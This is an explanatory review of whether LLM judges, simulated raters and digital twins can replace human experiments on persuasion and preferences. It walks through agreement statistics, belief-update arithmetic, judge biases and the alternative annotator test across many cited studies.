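# Can LLM Judges Replace Human Experiments on Beliefs and Preferences?

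## What an LLM judge measures and what a human experiment measures

A large language model (LLM) is a program that is trained on very large amounts of text and writes replies to instructions, called prompts. Researchers who study opinion, persuasion or taste have traditionally recruited people, shown them something, and recorded what they chose or believed. Many researchers now put some of the same questions to an LLM instead, asking it to pick the better of two answers, name the more convincing argument, or state how a person of a given age and politics would respond.

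Much of the appeal of replacing people with a model is the lower cost. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) paid each of 2,058 Americans $37 to answer survey questions for about two and a half hours over roughly five weeks. Researchers who use a model don't have to recruit participants or deal with dropouts. Automated tests can also cover high-risk forms of persuasion, such as manipulation, that researchers could not ethically try on people, as Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) point out in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*. Whether a model is a sound substitute depends on what the study is supposed to measure, and research on persuasion shows how easily that question is overlooked.

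### A persuasion study with a model as its audience

In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, picks a side. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) applied the method to questions with no agreed answer, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They asked four models for their positions on 300 such questions and kept the 145 on which each model's answer stayed the same when the wording changed. The models then debated one another, with three turns each. A less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged all the debates, and its decisions were the measure of persuasiveness.

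All four models scored higher when they argued for the position they had earlier given as their own. A second judge, GPT-5-chat, then compared pairs of arguments by the same debater on the same question, one for the debater's own position and one against it. It rated the arguments *against* the debater's own position as more relevant, clearer and better supported. The study cannot show why the two results went in opposite directions, because the judging model, the material (a whole debate or a single argument) and the question put to the judge all changed between the measurements.

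The debate judge's prompt was also ambiguous. It asked both which debater was more convincing and which stance was right, but only the stance counted in the results. When different debaters repeatedly argued the same question, Haiku chose the same stance about 85% of the time, where the lowest possible figure is 50%. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs strongly influenced its decisions. That is plausible, but they did not ask Haiku for its view before the debates, and it would be just as consistent if one side simply had the better case.

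The first limitation the paper lists is that it had no human judges. According to the paper, a model will probably imitate human judgment poorly on subjective questions in particular, because the judge's prior beliefs matter a great deal there. It suggests measuring those beliefs in future work. A year later, the same group did so with human participants in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

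### Judges, simulated raters and digital twins

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores a text, or chooses between texts, in place of a human rater. Haiku and GPT-5-chat were both used as LLM judges. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard prompt wording, in which the model is told to act as an impartial judge of an AI assistant's answers. The model is not asked to answer on behalf of any person or group.

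A simulated rater answers as a particular person, or kind of person, would. The researcher's description of that person (age, politics, personality, opinions) is called the persona. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used a minimal persona. They took posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion, invite replies, and publicly mark any reply that changed their view. They gave the model one post, told it that it had written the post, and asked whether a given reply had changed its mind.

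A digital twin is a simulated rater meant to answer new questions as one real person would. Researchers build it from that person's earlier answers or interview. Toubia and colleagues built theirs from several hundred survey answers per person, on topics ranging from personality to spending habits. But *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes every twin as a lossy representation, because no set of inputs captures a whole person.

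| Role | What the prompt contains | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge (Carro and colleagues) | An instruction to be an impartial judge; a definition of relevance; a moral question; two opposing arguments, A and B | "Argument A" or "Argument B", and nothing else |
| Simulated rater (Chen and colleagues) | A forum post that the model is to treat as its own; one reply; the question whether the reply changed its view | True or false, with a written justification |
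| Digital twin (Toubia and colleagues) | One person's past survey answers; a new survey question; an instruction to stay consistent with those answers | An answer in the survey's own format, such as a 5 on a 7-point scale |

The role an LLM is given affects the result. Chen and colleagues gave eight models the same posts and replies twice, first in the role of the poster and then as an outside observer predicting whether the poster's view would change. Every model's output showed fewer changed minds in the observer role than in the poster role. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave the same verdict in both roles in only 41% of cases. A statement that a study "used an LLM to measure persuasion" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the LLM's role.

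### Four quantities a study may want

Suppose a researcher has two arguments for a new tax and wants to know which is better. This can mean which text is clearer, cites more evidence, or is more convincing by some standard. A single competent reader can judge this, and if the standard is explicit enough, other readers can check the judgment.

The average preference of a population is a fact about people. If 60% of adults would choose argument A, a judge that picks A every time agrees with the majority, but its answers don't show how large that majority is.

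A population also has heterogeneity, meaning real differences between people in what they believe, prefer or are moved by. An average of 4 on a scale from 1 to 7 could come from a group in which everyone answers 4 or from one in which half answer 1 and half answer 7, and a government planning a tax would want to know which group it had. Asking one model the same question many times does not reproduce this spread. When Carro and colleagues asked each of their debaters the same question six times, the entropy of the answers, a measure of variability with a maximum here of 1.10, averaged between 0.01 and 0.02. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (Madden, 2025) argues more generally that a model's outputs reflect what is plausible given its training text and are not draws from a human population, however many a researcher collects.

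Personas and digital twins are attempts to restore the differences between people. A method can match average answers without reproducing those differences, so *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) scores averages, spread and individual answers separately. Across people, the twins' answers correlated with those of their human counterparts at only about 0.20.

The last quantity is the treatment effect, the difference that an intervention makes compared with not receiving it. The intervention is whatever the study exposes people to, such as an argument, a debate or a conversation with an AI. For beliefs, the average treatment effect is

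*average belief if people read the argument − average belief if the same people do not read it.*

Nobody can both read an argument and not read it, so experimenters randomly assign people to read it or not, then compare the two groups.

When an LLM judge calls an argument convincing, it is rating the text. A persuasion experiment measures the treatment effect, which is how much reading the argument changes people's opinions. The rating and the effect can easily differ. A strong argument may change no one's mind if everyone has already heard it, and a reader who already agreed may sincerely call an argument convincing without changing their opinion.

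Published tests of how persuasive models are use one name for all these quantities. Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted nine automated tests and ran them on the same fifteen models. In one, a judge compares a written rationale with a reference text. In another, a simulated person reports how strongly they intend to eat less meat, once after the first round of a conversation and again after the last. A third records how many dollars a model playing the target agrees to give to a model playing a con artist. The eight tests that gave stable results ranked the models quite differently, with an average rank correlation of 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

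Tests that scored the same kind of outcome agreed no better than tests that scored different kinds, so the mixture of outcomes does not appear to explain their disagreement. The task and some models' refusal to manipulate seem to have mattered more, though eight tests are too few to settle it. Checks against people are more directly relevant. Dementaviciute and colleagues report that automated methods that score arguments agree strongly with human judgments, while agreement is mixed for methods that measure changes in belief or behaviour. A model's success at judging arguments is therefore weak evidence that it can estimate a treatment effect.

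### Prior belief and belief update

One reason for the gap is that people do not all start from the same place. A person's prior belief is what they think about a claim, and how strongly, before the intervention. Their belief update is the difference between their belief afterwards and that prior belief. Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a probability, shows how the two are connected. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

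*odds after the argument = prior odds × likelihood ratio.*

The likelihood ratio measures an argument's strength as evidence for a claim. It is the probability of encountering such an argument if the claim is true, divided by the probability of encountering it if the claim is false. If every reader thinks an argument is three times as likely to appear when the claim is true as when it is false, the ratio is 3 for all of them.

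| Prior belief | Prior odds | Odds after the argument | Belief afterwards | Belief update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 3 to 9 | 25% | +15 points |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | +25 points |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 27 to 1 | about 96% | about +6 points |

These three readers agree on how strong the argument is, but the undecided reader's belief shifts about four times as much as that of the reader who was nearly certain. An LLM judge could therefore estimate the argument's strength perfectly and still be unable to predict how much an audience's beliefs will change.

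Knowing the average prior belief would not be enough either. If everyone in one town gives the claim a 50% chance, and in another town half the residents give it 10% and half give it 90%, the average is 50% in both. But the argument raises that average by 25 points in the first town and by only about 11 in the second.

People also disagree about the likelihood ratio. Someone who distrusts the source may think the argument is equally likely to appear whether the claim is true or false, which makes the ratio 1 and the update zero. Someone who thinks such arguments mostly circulate in support of false claims has a ratio below 1 and should become less confident in the claim. Real people don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but it shows that people can update differently without disagreeing about the quality of an argument.

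Many persuasion studies concern questions of value, where it is awkward to ask for the probability that a claim is true. Researchers usually ask people to rate their agreement before and after reading, then take the difference. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in the UK for their stance on topics such as a universal basic income, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", before and after they read three Reddit comments. Participants also ranked the comments by how convincing they were, so the study measured both judgments of the texts and belief updates in the same people. Each simulated rater received one participant's persona and actual initial stance, then answered the same two questions.

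The starting point also matters on such a scale, because a person who already strongly agrees cannot move further up. In one of their nine tests, Dementaviciute and colleagues adjusted for this by dividing each change by the largest change possible from that starting point.

A belief update differs from a treatment effect because some of the change between the "before" and "after" answers would have happened without the intervention. People answer the same question differently on different days. When Toubia and colleagues repeated a set of questions at least two weeks later, the second answers matched the first with an accuracy of about 82%, on a measure where identical answers score 100%. Researchers can estimate this change with a comparison group that answers twice without receiving the intervention. The treatment effect is the average update in the exposed group minus the average update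 in the comparison group.

### The order of decisions

A researcher who is considering a model in place of people has several decisions to make, and the early ones constrain the rest.

1. Write down the sentence that the study is meant to support. "GPT-5-chat finds these arguments clearer" requires no participants. Neither does "these debaters win more often before a weaker model", which is a useful thing to know if weaker models will be the judges in practice. "These arguments change people's minds" is a claim about a treatment effect.

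2. Name the population, and decide whether differences within it matter. If they do, an accurate average is not enough. Madden recommends reporting the spread of the synthetic answers, and their accuracy against human answers, for each important subgroup.

3. Give the model the role that fits the quantity. A judge suits a verdict on a text. A question about how particular people would answer calls for simulated raters or twins, and if it concerns a change of belief they also need a starting point. Real prior beliefs have to come from real people, so some human data is necessary from this step on.

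4. Collect human answers to a sample of the same items, and fix in advance how much agreement will count as enough. Madden advises preregistering this human baseline, that is, publishing the plan before collecting the data. Human-human agreement, how often two people give the same judgment on the same item, is the natural yardstick, since people often disagree among themselves.

5. Decide what the model's answers will be used for. They may replace human answers, supplement them or only help to prepare the study. Madden favours the more modest uses: testing a questionnaire before it goes out, finding subgroups for which the model goes wrong, and directing scarce human measurements to where they will be most informative.

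6. If the claim is about people's beliefs, and the model has not passed a test on belief updates in particular, run the experiment with people. Whether arguments move a human audience more when the debater agrees with them is a question of this kind, and answering it takes participants who have stated their beliefs before the debate begins.

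## How closely LLM judges agree with human preferences

Researchers check an LLM judge by giving it items that people have also rated and comparing the answers. They have tested judges on chatbot replies, health advice, advertisements, research proposals, political texts and ideas for new products. Agreement ranges from very close to worse than chance. The variation comes partly from differences between the tasks and partly from the choice of statistic.

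### Raw agreement, kappa and rank correlation

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which the judge and a person give the same answer. Suppose both compare the same 100 pairs of texts and choose A or B each time:

| | Person chose A | Person chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge chose A | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Judge chose B | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 60 + 20 = 80 pairs, so raw agreement is 80%. But each of them chooses A 70% of the time, and two raters with that habit would often agree even if neither read the texts. They would both choose A in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and both choose B in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, which makes 58% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa is the agreement above chance, as a share of the most that was possible above chance:

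*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52.*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. If both raters had chosen A half the time, the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.60. If both had chosen A 90% of the time, chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so kappa would be slightly negative.

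Correcting for chance agreement matters with real data too. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) separately classified the same political texts. They agreed with one another on 90% of texts when deciding whether a text dealt with commercial issues, and on 88% when deciding whether it dealt with fiscal policy. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does but allows more than two raters, was 0.37 for commercial issues and 0.73 for fiscal policy. Few texts dealt with commercial issues, so coders who mostly answered "no" would often agree by chance.

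For scores on a scale, researchers usually report a correlation. Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order in which two raters place the items. If people rank five essays 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a judge ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, four essays are one place out and the squared differences add up to 4. With *n* items and no ties,

*rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 24 ÷ 120 = 0.8.*

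A judge that scores every essay 20 points too high can still have a rank correlation of 1 with human scores. It can also have a Pearson correlation of 1, because that measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. Someone who needs the scores themselves to be right should also look at the average error.

### From general chat to professional advice

Much of the early confidence in LLM judges came from the 2023 MT-Bench study, in which Zheng and colleagues had people and GPT-4 compare chatbots' answers to general questions. GPT-4 agreed with the human choice more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other.

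Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, made the same kind of comparison on specialist questions. They wrote 25 requests about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo answer each one. Ten registered dietitians then picked the better diet answers, ten clinical psychologists picked the better mental health answers, and GPT-4 did both.

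With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%. Agreement rose to 68% and 64% when the prompt told it to act as an expert in the field. The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%. The four-point gain from the expert prompt is small, so it is weak evidence that such prompts help.

Szymanski and colleagues then put the same questions to ten laypeople in each field. GPT-4 agreed with them 80% of the time in both fields, and the expert prompt lowered this to 76%. GPT-4 therefore agreed with laypeople about as often as it had with the human raters in the MT-Bench study, but much less often with experts. One possible reason is that developers tune their models largely on ratings from laypeople, though the researchers did not test this.

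The written explanations are more worrying than the percentages. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told someone what disorder they probably had based on a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems. It also tended to treat the more detailed answer as the clearer one, while the experts wanted answers a client could understand. If laypeople overlook the same problems, high agreement with them is no reason to trust the judge on health advice.

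### Differences across twenty tasks

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, combined 20 existing datasets into JUDGE-BENCH, which has more than 70,000 items that people had rated. They gave 11 models the same items, usually with the instructions that the human raters had received. GPT-4o agreed best with the human raters overall, with an average kappa of 0.28 for categorical ratings and an average rank correlation of 0.50 for scores.

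The results behind those averages vary widely. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.84 when it judged which of two answers followed an instruction, but 0.58 on a second, deliberately difficult set, where one of the weaker models dropped to 0.06. GPT-4o's scores for steps in mathematical reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.82 with people's scores. For one set of chatbot conversations, the correlation was only 0.22, although a single human rater reached 0.61 against the combined human ratings. Every model did poorly at judging how engaging a text was.

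LLM judges agreed least with people on safety. GPT-4o had a kappa of −0.24 on one set of conversations. Human raters also agreed only weakly with each other on that set, with a kappa of 0.27 between one rater and the group. Some models refused to rate sensitive material, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced unusable replies with random ones. But random replies push kappa towards zero, so they can't explain a clearly negative value. Neither adding examples to the prompt nor telling models to reason step by step reliably improved agreement.

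In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small models agreed poorly with human raters even though the raters agreed closely with one another, so inconsistent human ratings don't explain the gap. Nine people scored 300 short answers from 0 to 100, and the scores of any two raters correlated at 0.97 on average. LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are small enough to run on a personal computer, scored the same answers using a detailed list of criteria. Their scores correlated with the human average at only 0.28 and 0.34.

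Both models also scored the answers too high, LLaMA by 23 points on average and Qwen by nearly 10. Yet their scores were extremely consistent. LLaMA gave 97% of the answers the same score in all three attempts. A researcher who checked only whether the scores were stable across reruns would have concluded that the judge worked well.

The small judges did best on factual questions, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.68. They did badly on reasoning and writing, where neither got above 0.16. In mathematics, LLaMA's correlation was close to zero and Qwen's was 0.51. With only 60 answers in each category, these figures are rough, but they show that the overall figure is a poor guide to how a judge will perform in a particular use.

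### Advertisements and research proposals

Two studies from 2026 found that even the strongest models of the time had low agreement with human preferences on questions with no written criteria for what makes one option better.

*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines where an advertisement should go in a chatbot's answer. The researchers matched each of 258 conversations with an advertisement and placed it before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. Readers compared two placements at a time on six questions, including which version read more smoothly, which advertisement they would sooner click and which version they preferred overall. They could also declare a tie. They judged every pair of placements both with and without a label marking the advertisement as sponsored.

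Eight leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the human reader 44% to 50% of the time. Random guessing among three options would agree 33% of the time. Readers surely differ about such small changes, so no judge could get near 100%, and the figures are not comparable with the 80% from general chat.

Even so, the human answers were more predictable than the models' accuracy suggested. Ai and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on some of the human answers and tested it on new conversations. Training raised its accuracy from 37% to 56% for unlabelled advertisements and from 40% to 51% for labelled ones, higher than all eight larger models in both cases.

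The models' overall preferences also differed from readers'. Readers liked an unlabelled advertisement best when it came late in the answer, and a labelled one best when it came after the answer. Seven of the eight models preferred both kinds after the answer. Pooling more judgements from these models would not have corrected the difference.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each set of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal an estimated 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, the estimate was 68%, counting only judgments that researchers made with strong confidence.

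Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points on the five-point scale. This left 92 pairs, on which estimated human agreement was 77%. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Someone guessing at random would score between about 40% and 60% in 95 of 100 attempts, so even this result is hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the leaders on other benchmarks, scored near chance.

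Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap. Fable 5 already reached 69% agreement on 74 pairs of proposals that addressed different research questions. When both proposals addressed the same question, models seem to have given too much weight to how well each one answered it. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither side had made a proper effort, since the researchers spent roughly ten minutes on each proposal and the model had no web search. That is a fair objection to treating the result as a limit on what models can do, but it matters less to someone who wants to know whether a model's quick verdict can replace an expert's.

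### Where models match people

Nakamura and colleagues found much closer agreement when models applied written rules to political texts. They drew 100 texts from each of 14 published studies. Thirteen models and the three authors, all doctoral students, classified the texts using the same instructions. One task was to decide whether a speech contained moral rhetoric.

In the seven tasks on which the human coders were more consistent, their average alpha was 0.61. All the models except Mistral 7B, the oldest, had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with the humans. In the other seven tasks, the human coders' average alpha was 0.28, and the same models had alphas between 0.29 and 0.44 with the humans. People recruited online did worse than the models at matching the authors' classifications.

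Models and people also had trouble with the same texts. In the more consistent group of tasks, a model matched one coder on about 89% of texts when the other two coders agreed, and on 66% when they did not. Unclear instructions were part of the problem. When the researchers rewrote the rules for one task, their agreement with one another rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached 0.54 to 0.64.

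The human coders had no training or practice round, so a well-prepared team would have set a higher standard. The study is good evidence for using a model to apply explicit rules, such as deciding whether a text mentions taxes, but it provides little evidence about whether a model can judge which text people prefer.

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tests preference much more directly. Americans read pairs of short biographies that differed in income, lifespan, work, family and much else, and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. The analysis covers 2,907 people and almost 30,000 choices. GPT-5.4 received the same pairs and was told to choose as a person would, so it acted as a simulated rater with almost no persona. The human results were unpublished at the time, so the model could not have learned them in training.

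GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice between two lives better than another person did. Two people who saw the same pair chose the same life 61% of the time (a correlation of 0.22). GPT-5.4 agreed with a random person about 66% of the time when it answered immediately (a correlation of 0.33) and about 68% of the time when it reasoned first (0.36).

A single person's choice is an unreliable guide to what others want. When people saw the same pair of lives again four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74% of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues used these figures to separate random variation from real differences in preference. They estimate that GPT-5.4 picked the life that most people truly preferred in 86% of pairs when it answered immediately and 92% when it reasoned first, although each estimate has a standard error of about 12 points.

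They also compared how much income people and the model would give up for other things, and here reasoning moved the model further from people. The published coefficients imply that GPT-5.4, when it answered immediately, valued a longer life relative to income about 45% more than people did, a difference that could be due to chance. When it reasoned first, it valued a longer life more than twice as highly as people did. The reasoning version is the better choice for predicting only which life more people would prefer, but the wrong one for estimating how much income people would give up for an extra year of life.

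Companies are interested in similar questions about products. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Colgate-Palmolive and PyMC Labs, used 57 surveys on ideas for personal-care products, in which 9,300 Americans had rated how likely they were to buy a product on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash played the same consumers, with a persona for each that included details such as age and income.

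When asked for a number, the models nearly always gave a 3, although most people had given a 4 or a 5. So Maier and colleagues had the models answer in a sentence. They turned the sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar it was to five reference sentences, one for each point on the scale. They then converted the similarities into probabilities for the five ratings. With this method, the match between the distributions of GPT-4o's ratings and human ratings rose from 0.26 to 0.88, on a measure where 1 means identical.

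Maier and colleagues report that the method achieves 90% of human test-retest reliability. To calculate this, they correlated the average human rating of each product with the average simulated rating, then divided the result by the correlation between two halves of the human panel. If the two halves correlated at 0.80, the model's correlation with people would be 0.72. The average human ratings were so close together, with a standard deviation of 0.1, that even two halves of the same panel would not rank the products identically. Because the calculation uses product averages, the 90% does not measure how often the method correctly predicts an individual consumer's rating.

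This result is still useful to a company deciding which of 57 ideas to develop. But it concerns averages over at least 150 people, in which the oddities of individual answers largely cancel out. The result also depends on the personas. Without the demographic details, Gemini's overall spread of ratings was even closer to the human one, at 0.91, but the model became much worse at telling popular products from unpopular ones, and its share of the attainable correlation fell from 92% to 50%.

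### Position, length and self-preference

An LLM judge can favour an answer for reasons unrelated to its quality, the best documented being the order in which the answers appear. Ai and colleagues had eight judges compare each pair of placements twice, with the order reversed the second time. On average, 31% of the verdicts were inconsistent, and even the most consistent judge had a rate of 24%.

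Order affects people too, but not always in the same way as LLM judges. In the life-story experiment, people were slightly more likely to choose the first story. GPT-5.4, when it answered immediately, favoured the second about five times as strongly. Researchers can remove much of this effect by running each comparison in both orders, or by randomising the order as Szymanski and colleagues did. A verdict that changes with the order is best treated as a tie.

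A common worry is that LLM judges favor longer answers even when they are no better. In Tiwari's study, scores were only weakly correlated with length (0.09 for LLaMA and −0.11 for Qwen, compared with 0.16 for the human raters). Controlling for length changed the judges' correlation with the human ratings by less than 0.03. But the longest answer had only 365 characters, so the result may not carry over to essays or reports.

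Self-preference is the tendency of a model to favour its own writing. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4's win rate was about 10% higher when it was the judge than when people were, and Claude-v1's was about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and Zheng and colleagues thought their data too limited to establish whether models have a self-preference. Bavaresco and colleagues found that all their models agreed with people more on human-written text than on machine-written text. They suspect a bias towards machine-written text, but the human and machine texts came from different tasks, which could also explain the gap. Even with this uncertainty, it is safer not to use a model to judge comparisons that include its own output.

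### Which tasks produce high or low agreement

The table compares the studies in which raters chose between two options. Where a study used several prompts, it gives the best result.

| Choice | Model and person agree | Two people agree |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers to general questions (Zheng and colleagues) | over 80% | about 80% |
| Diet advice, judged by dietitians (Szymanski and colleagues) | 68% | 75% |
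| Mental-health advice, judged by psychologists (Szymanski and colleagues) | 64% | 72% |
| Proposals for AI safety research (Baig and colleagues) | 60% | 77% |
| Life stories (Abdel Haq and colleagues) | 68% | 61% |

Agreement of 68% is disappointing for diet advice and impressive for life stories, because dietitians agree with one another much more than people choosing a life do. A percentage without the human figure beside it is close to meaningless. (Even a model that beats the human figure may not be a good replacement, for reasons that need a fuller treatment.)

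Disagreement among people limits how closely any LLM judge can match them, as the political texts show. Judges can also fail when people agree closely, as the small judges did with Tiwari's nine raters, who were almost unanimous.

A better predictor of agreement is whether someone could write down the standard for judging. Models did well at checking whether an answer followed an instruction and at applying a codebook, and they did better when the codebook was clearer. They did badly at judging how engaging a text was, where an advertisement belonged and which research idea was more promising. For these judgments, people seem to rely on experience or reactions that the prompt does not contain. The success of the small model trained on readers' choices suggests that examples can supply some of what instructions leave out.

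Agreement also depends on whose judgment the model has to match. GPT-4 was 16 to 20 points closer to laypeople than to professionals on the same health questions, and Bavaresco and colleagues found the same pattern for every model on graded tasks. Agreement with specialists is therefore likely to be lower than the published figures for general chat.

LLM judges probably agree with people more closely when the options differ more. The life stories differed in dozens of ways, while the advertisements differed only in their position. But a large difference is not enough, since the models could barely distinguish the research proposals in TASTE, which were at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

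Finally, averages are easier to match than individual answers. Maier and colleagues ranked products fairly well using models whose direct answers were nothing like those of real consumers. Averaging removes random errors but not preferences that the models share, so it would not have helped with the advertisements.

Using a stronger model does not fix poor agreement on a task that is badly suited to LLM judges. Nearly all the recent models in Nakamura's study performed similarly, and the leaders on other benchmarks were close to chance on the safety proposals. The published results can therefore help researchers estimate how much human checking a new task will need. It is reasonable to expect high agreement when the standard is explicit and the audience is general, but not when the answer depends on an expert's unwritten sense of what is good.

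## Deciding whether the agreement justifies replacing people

A model can match people more often than they match one another without any information about individuals, so a higher match rate does not by itself justify replacing them. Suppose 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B. A model that always answers A matches a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, while two randomly chosen people match only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). The model's rate is 12 points higher, although its answers don't show who prefers B or why.

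If a share *p* of people, more than half, choose A, the advantage of always answering A is

*p − [p² + (1 − p)²] = (1 − p) × (2p − 1).*

On a question with two possible answers, a model that gives the popular answer can agree with a person more often than another person does. This is because a comparison between two people includes the personal quirks of both, while a comparison with the model includes the quirks of only one. The advantage is largest, at 12.5 percentage points, when 75% of people choose the popular answer, and it shrinks to zero when people are unanimous or evenly divided.

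The same arithmetic applies to published claims that models exceed human-human agreement. In the life-story study, the model's 68% exceeded the human figure of 61%, but a model that always picked the more popular life could have matched people at most about 73% of the time. The result is good evidence that the model often identified the popular choice, but it doesn't show that the model could predict which participants would choose differently.

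Such claims are even weaker when most labels are the same. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports that an LLM pipeline matched three experts on 95.7% of labels, while the experts matched one another on 92.6%. However, the great majority of the labels were "correct". If each expert had marked 96% of items "correct" and chosen the other 4% at random, two experts would have agreed on about 92% of items, and a program that marked everything "correct" would have matched each expert on 96%. The two percentages alone cannot show that the pipeline detected any errors.

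### The alternative annotator test

Researchers often set a threshold for agreement, but whether a judge passes can depend on the statistic they use. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) first required a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, which 36 of 54 judges achieved. Of those, 27 passed a second check, which compared each judge's kappa with the kappa between people.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a procedure that ends in a yes-or-no decision. An annotator is a person who labels or rates items for a study. The test, known as the alt-test, compares the model with each annotator in turn:

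1. Leave out one person. For each item, score the model by the share of the remaining people who gave the same label as the model, and score the left-out person in the same way. For numerical ratings, use the distance from the other people's ratings instead, so that a smaller distance means a better score.

2. Calculate two advantage probabilities. *ρ(model)* is the share of items on which the model's score is at least as high as the person's, and *ρ(person)* is the share on which the person's score is at least as high as the model's. A tie counts for both.

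3. Allow for cost. Because a model is cheaper than a person, it may do slightly worse and still be worth using. The researcher chooses an allowance, *ε*, and the model has to satisfy *ρ(model) > ρ(person) − ε*. Calderon and colleagues suggest an *ε* of 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 when they are trained workers and 0.1 when they are crowd workers recruited online.

4. Check that the result is unlikely to be due to chance. On each item, let *d* be 1 if only the person did better, −1 if only the model did better, and 0 for a tie. If *d* has mean *m* and standard deviation *s* over *n* items, then *t = (m − ε) ÷ (s ÷ √n)*. A sufficiently negative *t* counts as a win for the model over that person.

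5. Repeat this for everyone, with a correction for running several related tests. The winning rate, *ω*, is the number of wins divided by the number of people. The model passes if *ω* is at least 0.5.

Suppose three experts, Ana, Ben and Carla, each pick the better text in 100 pairs. On 15 pairs, all three agree and the model picks the other text. On 12 pairs, Ana disagrees with the other two and the model agrees with them. The same happens with Ben on 8 pairs and with Carla on 1. Every other comparison is a tie, often because the two remaining people disagree, so that any answer matches exactly one of them. With *ε* = 0.2:

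| Person left out | Model better | Person better | Tie | ρ(model) | ρ(person) | t | p-value | Model wins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | 15 | 73 | 0.85 | 0.88 | −3.26 | 0.0008 | Yes |
| Ben | 8 | 15 | 77 | 0.85 | 0.92 | −2.73 | 0.004 | Yes |
| Carla | 1 | 15 | 84 | 0.85 | 0.99 | −1.59 | 0.057 | No |

After the correction, the smallest p-value must be below about 0.009 and the second smallest below about 0.018. The model still wins against Ana and Ben, so its winning rate is 2/3 and it passes. If the three were crowd workers and *ε* were 0.1, the model would win against none of them and fail.

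A model can pass without being as good as a person. These counts are compatible with people agreeing with one another on 80% of pairs and with the model on only 72%. The allowance, *ε*, makes up the difference, so the result depends heavily on its size. When Calderon and colleagues varied *ε* for four models, almost all of them passed on almost every dataset when *ε* was above 0.3, and almost all failed when it was below 0.05. Researchers should therefore choose and justify *ε* before they see the results.

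The test needs at least three people, because two cannot show a consensus, and at least 30 items per person. Between 50 and 100 items are usually enough with an *ε* of 0.2, and 100 to 150 with an *ε* of 0.1. Adding more people doesn't help if each rates too few items. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 people rate ten pairs each, which left too little data to test the model against any one of them. It instead reported the average of *ρ(model)*, which is useful for comparing judges but doesn't determine whether the model can replace people.

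### How often models pass

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. Five passed at identifying the sentiment of restaurant reviews. With a plain prompt, none passed on the MT-Bench comparisons of chatbot answers or on a set of summary ratings. With four examples in the prompt, two models passed on the summary ratings. Telling models to reason step by step made results worse in 45% of cases.

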